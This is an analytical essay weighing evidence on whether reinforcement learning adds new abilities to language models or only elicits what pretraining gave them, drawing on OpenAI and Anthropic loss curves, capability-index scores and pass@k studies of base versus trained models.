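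If loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

Later RL can't change a base model's loss, so a simple test is to plot each finished model's capability against the loss of its base model. If RL only elicits abilities the base model already has, the models should lie near a single curve. If RL adds abilities, models whose base models have equal loss should spread apart in capability as they receive more RL.

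A model with little RL may sit below the curve because nobody has yet drawn out what it can do, so a gap between it and a model with heavy RL fits both views. Whether the gap keeps growing after the easy gains are over is more informative.

### OpenAI's scores

In the post OpenAI published, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could make good use of a chain of thought. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results began once the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This is his main evidence that surprising new abilities come mostly from better prediction. He expects more of them at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

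The test text is OpenAI's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot. Because the code is private, a model is unlikely to have memorised it from the web, but code is a narrow kind of text. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

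The pattern is only weak evidence that lower loss caused the new abilities. Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematics results but points out that everything about these models was improving over the same period. RL was improving too, and Pachocki does not report how much of it the mathematics model had received. He also concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The levels of 0.91 and 0.76 were therefore matched to abilities only after those abilities had appeared. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is closer to a prediction, but a vague one, since almost any impressive new ability would satisfy it.

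Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to correspond to large leaps in intelligence. According to the press account of Anthropic's reply described below, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has 0.732. The unreleased model would have removed nearly half of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor were 0.70, but only about a ninth if it were 0.50. Without knowing the floor, a researcher can't say how large a gain in ability to expect from that step if the thin-layer view is right.

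### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit on development, partly because it does not reflect what happens in RL.

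To show this, he set each model's loss beside its score on a capability index. The index deals with a practical problem, which is that no single benchmark can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The older model fails every question on a hard test and the newer one passes every question on an easy test. A set of notes on the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it borrows item response theory from educational testing, and places models and benchmarks on one scale. In the usual form of the calculation, the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* is

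score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a* were 0.1, a model 10 points higher would score 73% and one 20 points higher would score 88%. A computer fits all the values of *C*, *D* and *a* together, so a model needs results on only some of the benchmarks.

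The unit is arbitrary, and ten points need not represent the same gain in ability at both ends of the scale. The scores also have sizeable errors. In the public version, Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 128.8 (range 124.2 to 130.7) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (range 159.0 to 164.9). Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, on which Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9, compared with 162.5 on Epoch's.

The fullest account of Kaplan's figures is a Chinese-language article by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). IT之家, another Chinese technology outlet, gives the same pairs for the older models but rounds some of the index scores.

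| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI (loss on OpenAI's test)** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic (loss on Anthropic's test)** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
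| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan warns that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves, because each laboratory uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The companies' index scores aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as released to the public.

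### What equal losses prove

The index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, with no change in loss. It rose by another 6.5 points from o1 to o3, while the loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than any of these three but scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan concludes that a limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

The pairs are convincing for a regulator's purposes, because a regulator cares about what a finished model can do, and it matters little whether RL created an ability or brought out one the base model already had. The pairs also suggest that the loss of a base model alone is a poor way to judge future models. A rule that predicted the index from OpenAI's losses would have been wrong by more than 20 points, far outside the index's margin of error.

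These results are much weaker evidence about where the ability came from. Pachocki says GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought productively, which prompted OpenAI to elicit the skill in a targeted way and so create reasoning models. If he is right, GPT-4o already had most of o1's ability, and the 15.5 points reflect how poorly earlier training had used it. The losses would be equal either way, so they can't show whether he is right. A direct test has to check whether the base model would produce the same solutions given enough attempts.

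The index also doesn't control for how much a model writes before answering, and reasoning models write far more. In Ord's comparison, o1 could match o3 if it used about three times as many tokens. So o1 may already have had the ability behind those 6.5 points, and o3 may have needed fewer tokens to use it. In that case, RL's effect would still be useful, but smaller than the index suggests.

The Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The first increase, from 130 to 132.9, is within the index's likely error. The second, to 140.5, came with Anthropic's first model that could reason at length before answering, so comparing the two models raises the same questions as comparing GPT-4o and o1.

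Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o had the reasoning training that o1 received. GPT-4.5 had a better base model, with lower loss, and scored 10 points higher on the index. Reasoning training on much the same base as GPT-4o's added 22 points. The comparison doesn't include GPT-4.5 with o3's training, which would score about 159 if the two gains simply added up.

The closest substitute may be GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing similar losses for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores about 162 on Epoch's index, roughly what adding the gains would predict. But GPT-5.5 came out more than a year later, may have a quite different base, and was scored on a different version of the index, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

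### A change of slope

A series of models can provide more evidence than a pair, because it shows whether progress slows. If RL only draws out a fixed amount of ability latent in the base model, gains should come in a burst and then slow until a better base model arrives. OpenAI's record does not look much like that. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

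Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of model capability grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and says that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on RL. In a recent comment on the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024. Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when its rate roughly doubled. Each company seems to have sped up once and then progressed steadily at the new rate. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may be due to the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

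If that is correct, OpenAI's record is some of the better evidence here against the ability claim. A single act of elicitation would raise the line once, but OpenAI's line became steeper and stayed steep while the base model hardly improved. A defender of the thin-layer view could reply that the base model had a lot of latent ability and OpenAI took more than a year to draw it out. That is possible, and o1 was certainly an early attempt. But the more years of progress the defender attributes to one level of loss, the less useful that level is for predicting what a model will be able to do.

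The evidence still has gaps. Over those years OpenAI also changed its data, its tools and the amount of computation its models use when answering, and the loss doesn't clearly reflect any of these changes. The gains may also be narrower than they appear from the index. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and the benchmarks that cover enough years lean towards programming and mathematics, where RL works best.

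### Why 2026 pulls the other way

The losses started to fall faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Anthropic's curve has a similar bend. Its loss was 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models, then 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for the internal model in November.

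This gives the thin-layer view new support, because the most striking abilities of 2026 came with better base models. If RL had become the main source of ability, developers would have had less reason to go back to pretraining, and the best results might have come from applying more RL to old base models. Kaplan holds that loss reflects a model's real ability far better than total training compute does. He says better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

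The Claude figures fit this quite well. Across the seven models in the table from Fable 5 onwards, the correlation between loss and index is −0.95, and each 0.01 fall in loss goes with a rise of about 5.6 points in the index. But any two quantities that move steadily over the same few months will correlate strongly. Anthropic was also improving its RL, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic now runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model receives rewards.

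Comparing models with similar losses gives a better idea of how much of the score is not explained by loss. Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points above the August internal model, although their losses differ by only 0.001. The internal model also scored below Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. Something other than the base model seems to account for a few points, perhaps because Anthropic had not finished post-training the internal model. But these differences are close to the index's error, so they are weak evidence.

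The speed of progress is a more serious problem for a simple link between loss and ability. According to 机器之心, METR estimated that the decline in OpenAI's loss sped up by 4 to 10 times but found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. The table shows a similar mismatch. Each 0.01 drop in loss accompanied a gain of 3.6 index points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but 1.9 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If small improvements near the loss floor produce larger leaps, as Pachocki expects, the second figure should be higher.

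This could still fit the thin-layer view if the index compresses progress at the top of the scale, or if OpenAI has not yet drawn out everything the new base models can do. Alternatively, RL may have contributed most of the growth before 2026 and a smaller share since, which would produce the same two curves.

It is also unclear whether anything unusual caused the fall in loss. On the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, when the curve bends, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, with unused ideas and computing power to draw on. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI helping with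 the work. This seems the most likely explanation so far. It would mean that trouble with pretraining partly caused the flat years from 2023 to 2025, when RL seemed to account for all the gains.

### What could distort the comparison

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a passage into 250 tokens and another's splits it into 225, and both models have a total loss of 225 on the passage. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00, even though they predict the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer generally fits more text into each token, so a real improvement between those two models could have looked like no improvement. Comparing GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is safer because they share a tokenizer.

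Dividing the total surprise by the number of bytes removes this problem. Both models in the example would score 0.32 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has proposed this unit for comparisons between laboratories. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text and reported 0.819. That figure is directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. This shows that a shared test is feasible, at least between companies that trust each other with private code.

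The choice of text matters as much as the unit. Mid-training on a mixture rich in code will lower the loss on OpenAI's test even if it does little for the model's knowledge of history or medicine. Measuring the loss before mid-training causes the opposite error. Any ability that mid-training adds then appears in the index but not in the loss, so it seems to come from RL even though the model learned it by predicting text.

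RL may also affect the loss indirectly if a developer reuses successful rollouts as pretraining text. The next model's loss on code could then fall, particularly if the test snapshot contains code that earlier models wrote. That fall would show that pretraining had improved, but some of the improvement could have come from RL.

Kaplan, arguing against limits, points out that a developer can make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no harm to the finished model. It could, for example, change how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each update) at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective. Customers wouldn't complain, because they don't choose a model for its pretraining loss. Kaplan is concerned with companies that want to stay under a cap, but the same choices can distort an honest comparison. If a developer measured one base model before the final learning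 rate reduction and another after it, their losses would differ for reasons that have little to do with what each can become after RL.

Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts it but thinks it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out data is small. Models may score better on a small set of code from a single company if they share its habits of style. Microsoft's score doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on the same text. OpenAI could check by repeating the measurement on several unrelated collections of text, without training anything new. Even if Ord is right, the comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would mostly hold, because it depends on the models having nearly the same base and hardly at all on the shape of the curve.

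If several models share a base, a graph that shows them as separate points exaggerates how much independent evidence there is, and outsiders mostly have to guess which models do. Ord's essay for Oxford AIGI describes o1, o3 and GPT-5 as products of RL on existing pretrained models. The equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 fit this description, and the slightly lower loss for o3 might mean that OpenAI had updated the base. The bases of 2026 models are less clear. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the model behind its main mathematical result was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same base.

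### An experiment that would separate the two views

None of the published comparisons controls both the base model and the RL training. A developer could do this by taking several base models with different losses and training each with several RL budgets. The base models should share a tokenizer and mid-training recipe, and all should get the same RL tasks. The tests should use problems unlike those tasks, include some work that a program can't check, and allow every model the same number of tokens per answer.

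Suppose two base models have losses of 0.90 and 0.80, and each is trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of RL. If RL only elicits abilities the base model already has, the first might score 130, 140, 143 and 143, and the second 145, 155, 158 and 158. Both level off, and the better base model stays ahead however much RL the other receives. If RL adds ability, the first might score 130, 140, 150 and 160, with no sign of levelling off. With enough RL, the weaker base model would then outscore the stronger one trained with a modest amount.

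At least two of the base models should have the same loss but different origins, such as a small model trained on a lot of text and a larger one trained on less. If the same RL brought them to very different levels of performance, loss would be a poor summary of what pretraining had supplied. That result would count against Pachocki's use of loss, but it would not show that RL caused the difference.

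Testing four base models would take four long RL runs rather than one run per combination, because a developer can save copies of the model during each run and test them all. The joint scaling law in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reaches large budgets only by extrapolation, so at least one of the new runs would have to approach the budgets that leading developers now use.

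A reasonable threshold would be two successive tenfold increases in RL on one base model, each adding at least five index points under these conditions. Five points is somewhat more than the error Epoch reports for a single recent model, and requiring two increases guards against mistaking the end of elicitation for something new. If scores level off within one tenfold increase, at levels that track the base model's loss, that would support the ability claim about as strongly as this kind of measurement can. If they keep rising, the claim could be defended only by arguing that RL was making common the solutions that the base model could already reach on rare attempts.

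## Whether trained models solve problems the base model cannot solve at any sampling budget

If RL only makes rare solutions common, a base model with enough attempts should solve everything its RL-trained version solves. Researchers can test this on open models by giving both versions the same problems and hundreds or thousands of attempts at each. On mathematics problems, small base models mostly catch up. Results are more mixed for unfamiliar puzzles and for tasks with many steps. A model can fail a many-step task thousands of times even if it has every skill the task requires.

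### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem is correct. A model that succeeds on a single attempt with probability *p* has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If it solves a problem 0.5% of the time, the chance that it fails all 256 attempts is 0.995²⁵⁶, or about 28%, so its pass@256 is about 72%. With only one attempt, the model would almost certainly fail and appear unable to solve the problem.

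Nobody knows *p* in advance, so researchers sample *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. With four attempts, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so pass@2 is 50%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right value on average. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the simpler formula would give 44%, and that method comes out too low on average.

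Researchers average pass@k over a set of problems and plot it against *k* for the base and trained models. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and RL raises six of them to 70% but lowers the other four to zero. With one attempt, the trained model leads by 42% to 2%. The curves cross at about 45 attempts, and by 256 the base model reaches 99% while the trained model stays at 60%.

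The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems with enough attempts. A crossing therefore suggests that RL concentrated the model on some of its solutions at the expense of others. RL may still have added something, because the trained model could have learned to solve two new problems while losing the ability to solve four others. Researchers have to compare the models problem by problem to find out.

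### Where the base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME and 128 on several larger sets. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Programming tasks and problems with images showed the same pattern.

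The problems solved before and after training overlap heavily. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

Longer training made the exchange clearer. These are the scores of one 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that the team had held back from training:

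| RL steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model usually has the advantage, but not always. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, several of the trained models finished slightly ahead at 256 attempts on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. In a typical case, the trained model solved 97.2% of the problems and the base model solved 96.2%, a difference of five problems.

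For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on data they chose, which let them see more of what RL was doing. The data included solved problems in three recognisable formats, two written as code and one in ordinary language. They then applied RL with school mathematics problems. Within one pass through those problems, a small model came to write almost entirely in one of the code formats. Its accuracy rose most during this shift, but the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts had fallen slightly by the end.

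RL seems to have selected among habits the model learned in pretraining, and not always the best ones. In one run with twice as much of a weaker format in the pretraining data, RL converged on that format and overall accuracy dropped. This is among the most direct evidence that RL acts as a thin layer, though it comes from very small models on easy problems.

It is less clear how much of the narrowing is inevitable. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty for departing from the base model's outputs preserved some of the other formats and kept the 64-attempt score stable, but Yue and colleagues found that adding such a penalty lowered the score at 128 attempts. The penalty's effect probably depends on the rest of the training setup.

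### Lucky guesses and better sampling

With enough attempts, a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 solved problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, excluding one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

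*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, a stricter metric than pass@k that counts an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. It compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with its RL-trained version, using another language model to grade each solution several times. RL appears to help more under CoT-Pass@K than under pass@k, and manual inspection showed that the base model often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

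The stricter count is better in principle, but it becomes unreliable when *k* is large. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions, and a model produces 50 flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer, the grader will accept at least one of them about 39% of the time. Programming is a cleaner check because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and base models caught up there too. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base models' lead in mathematics, but not all of it.

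If the solutions are already in the base model, a different way of sampling might produce them without training. Power sampling, a method from Karan and Du, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and then rescales. With a power of 4, an answer three times as probable as another becomes 81 times as probable. Karan and Du reported results close to those of RL on MATH500.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the method on three base models and found much smaller gains. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method raised MATH500 accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL reached 84.4%. On AIME, the method did no better than taking the most probable token at every step.

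They then generated text with the base model, but used the RL model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens, yet recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the RL model does, recovered 35% of the gain. But using the base model's own most likely token at the same 4% of positions raised accuracy from 10% to only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% using the RL model's tokens.

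This result supports both sides. The base model wrote 96% of the text, so most of the mathematics in these solutions must come from pretraining. However, the other 4% is about 250 tokens in a typical 6,200-token answer, and those tokens changed the course of the answer and nearly doubled its length. RL had taught the model what to write at certain points, and none of the team's methods for sampling from the base model alone recovered most of that benefit. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model, so gaining RL's accuracy need not reduce coverage as much.

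### Claims that RL moved the boundary

NVIDIA researchers made the best-known claim that RL can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. For ProRL (2025), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long on both mathematics and logic puzzles, and reported tasks that the starting model never solved and the trained model always did.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, retested two versions of that model in *The Invisible Leash?*. They used 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming and factual recall, allowing thousands of attempts on most. The later version solved 48 questions that the starting model missed, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the trained model succeeded 96% of the time on one attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.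 The earlier version kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle at the largest budgets tested, although the starting model's score kept rising with more attempts.

Some of the original gap may have come from answer format. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often gave answers that the checking program rejected, such as "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the program accepted only the right-hand side. ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection and usually followed the expected format. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more forms of answer before counting. Learning a format is a real improvement for users, but it is the kind of change we would expect from RL if it were a thin layer.

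The trained model had 175 losses and 48 gains largely because the starting model had already solved three quarters of the questions, leaving more to lose than to gain. The trained model failed 6.8% of the questions the starting model had solved, and solved 5.7% of the rest. Some of both the losses and the gains are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 46% chance that only one of two separate runs of 8,192 attempts will include a correct answer. Comparing two runs of the starting model would show how many gains and losses to expect from chance alone.

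ProRL also started from a model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, so it wasn't strictly a base model. RL may have added less to it than RL adds to a model that has only been pretrained.

It is hard to train a model with ordinary RL on puzzles it never solves, because a batch of failed attempts produces no update. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a puzzle on which four training methods never received a reward, even when two of them ran for about five times as long. All four methods learned to solve the task in a setting where the base model started with a success rate of about 20%.

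Partial credit can help a model learn tasks it never solves at first. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports programming tasks on which no sampled attempt by the starting model passed every test. Rewarding the model for each test it passed got learning started, but the rate of full solutions stayed below 0.01%. The researchers then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed until pass@k had risen by almost 100 percentage points.

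This is the best evidence here that RL without a teacher can train a model to solve, almost every time, problems it had appeared unable to solve. A defender of the thin-layer view could reply that the model needed some relevant skill from the start to earn partial credit. That seems right, but the finished model can still do reliably what its base model appeared unable to do at all.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest claim, in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's written solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty. On AIME and MATH500, this raised the average score at 256 attempts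 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed a problem, the trained models solved 226. The number of failures after training implies that they also failed in 38 cases where the starting model had succeeded.

The teacher supplied only twenty solutions per round, and the model improved on far more problems than the teacher demonstrated. But the main comparison did not test the teacher's solutions without RL, and other results suggest that such solutions can widen coverage by themselves. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every sampling budget. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on worked solutions maintained or widened coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while RL on the same problems narrowed it on four.

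The starting models in the curriculum experiment also scored suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved about 18% of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 within 256 attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base solved 37% of them within 16. A short limit on answer length or an unsuitable prompt could explain the difference, and either would make some problems look out of reach when they weren't. So although the training method looks promising, the experiment is weak evidence about what RL contributes.

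### Agents and larger models

An agent can look things up and react to what it finds, which might let RL build strategies that repeated guessing can't match. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with PASS@(k,T), a measure that limits both the number of attempts *k* and the rounds of tool use *T* in each attempt. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to search for the film to learn who directed it, so an agent limited to one search can't answer reliably however many attempts it gets.

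Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions and tested it on 100 questions of this two-stage kind. With one attempt per question, the trained model solved 33.5%, against 36.3% for the starting model, but with 64 attempts it solved 81%, against 77%. Its results improved relative to the starting model's as attempts increased, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found, and Zhai and colleagues concluded that RL had expanded what the agent could do.

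That conclusion is too strong for the numbers. The four-point lead comes from five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur in about 22% of such experiments. On 100 mathematics problems, which RL had not covered, a comparison of the same models showed three gained and three lost. A model that solves a question on 4% of attempts will also fail 64 times in a row about 7% of the time, so the questions it "could not solve" include some it might well have solved with another 64 attempts. According to the paper's own analysis, RL reweights strategies the model already had. The paper's useful contribution is to consider the number of steps allowed, which can matter as much as the number of attempts.

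Evidence on the effect of model size is limited and partly contradictory. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on AIME the pass@k curves of a 7-billion-parameter model and its base crossed, while those of a 32-billion-parameter pair did not. The paper suggests that RL may more easily uncover new lines of reasoning in a stronger base model. But Yue and colleagues saw a 32-billion-parameter base model overtake its RL-trained version on AIME 2024. The training recipes differed, and the cross-domain paper warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

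None of these experiments used a model close in size to the leading ones, and outsiders can't sample from the base models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A larger base model occasionally solves harder problems, which gives RL more to build on. The leading developers also use far more RL, on many more kinds of task, and can introduce harder problems as a model improves. RL is therefore more likely to expand the range of problems a model can solve at the leading developers than in a few hundred training steps on school and competition mathematics. However, the longest runs described here tended to lose coverage as they went on, and nobody has shown that scale prevents this. The small experiments are good evidence that RL can greatly raise a score while adding almost nothing to what a model can solve, but little evidence that it has to work that way in a leading model.

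### Why no budget settles the matter

Taken literally, the question is trivial, because a base model with an unlimited sampling budget would solve every problem. It gives every possible token some probability, so it gives some probability to every possible written solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program picking tokens at random would also solve everything.

Common sampling settings create the opposite problem. Yue et al., Wu et al. and Zhang et al. all used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. If every solution needs a discarded token, the model will fail at any budget, even though its probability of success was above zero before the cut.

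A finite test can put an upper limit on a model's success rate. If the model fails *n* times in a row, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. This limit is 4.6% after 64 failures, 0.29% after 1,024, and 0.018% after 16,384, the largest budget in any of these experiments.

A success rate below 0.29% may still be high enough for RL to use. If a developer makes 500 attempts at every training task, as in the earlier example, a model with a 0.2% success rate on each task would succeed at least once on 63% of them, and RL could reinforce those successes. An evaluator who tried one of these tasks 1,024 times would have a 13% chance of seeing no success at all. The evaluator could therefore conclude that the base model never solves a task when it solves it often enough for RL to reinforce.

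### How long tasks create apparent new abilities

The problem gets much worse when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all go right, and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the task about 0.003% of the time (0.9¹⁰⁰). If RL raises the success rate per step to 99%, the trained model completes it about 37% of the time.

The base model could already do each step nine times out of ten. RL has cut the error rate to a tenth, which is a considerable achievement, but it hasn't taught the model to do anything it couldn't do before. The results would still look like clear proof of a new ability, because an evaluator who gave the base model 1,024 attempts would have a 97% chance of seeing only failures, while the trained model would succeed on more than a third of its attempts.

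In real tasks, however, agents can notice mistakes and go back to fix them. If the base model repaired half its errors, its effective success rate per step would be 95% and it would complete the task 0.6% of the time. The same 1,024 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Whether a base model seems capable of a long task can therefore depend on a fairly small difference in how often it checks its work.

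Failures in agentic programming often look more like near misses than missing skills. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs on the DeepSWE benchmark by a model before RL. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the behaviour it was supposed to add, and 84% of the runs broke nothing that had worked before. After RL, the median run on the benchmark took 98 steps, down from 150, which left fewer chances for something to go wrong. However, the last few tests may have covered the hardest part of the job, so the model may still have lacked a skill it needed.

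Wu and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, which they did not test, for the puzzles on which ProRL kept its lead. To colour a graph, a model has to make many small assignments that all fit together. It may do fairly well on each assignment and still almost never produce a complete colouring.

Whether such a combination counts as new is partly a matter of definition. Most new human skills also combine old ones, and most people would say that a mathematician who proves a theorem from familiar lemmas has done more than sharpen an existing skill. But the thin-layer view is about where ability comes from, so it holds if both the parts and the knowledge of how to join them came from pretraining. If the model had the parts but couldn't join them before RL, then RL supplied something important. Pass@k on the whole task can't be used to distinguish these cases.

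### Tests that look inside the task

The simplest improvement is to measure success at each step. An evaluator can cut off a successful run by the trained model just before a given step and have the base model continue from there many times. A checker then counts how often the base model's next step is acceptable.

Two base models can each complete a 100-step task about 0.003% of the time for different reasons. One gets every step right 90% of the time. The other gets 99 of the steps right 99% of the time but succeeds at the remaining one only once in 10,000 attempts. Their scores on the whole task would be almost the same at any practical sampling budget, but testing each step separately 1,000 times would distinguish them. The first model would succeed about 900 times on every step, while the second would probably never succeed on its hardest step. If RL makes that step reliable, it has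 come much closer to adding an ability than if it makes the first model more consistent.

This test can overstate the base model's ability, because the trained model's earlier steps may already contain the plan that made the difference. Evaluators can also swap in the other direction. Zhai and colleagues gave each of their models the searches and results that the other had collected, and accuracy changed by less than two points either way, within the noise of about four points. A larger version of that experiment could show whether RL had improved the plan or its execution.

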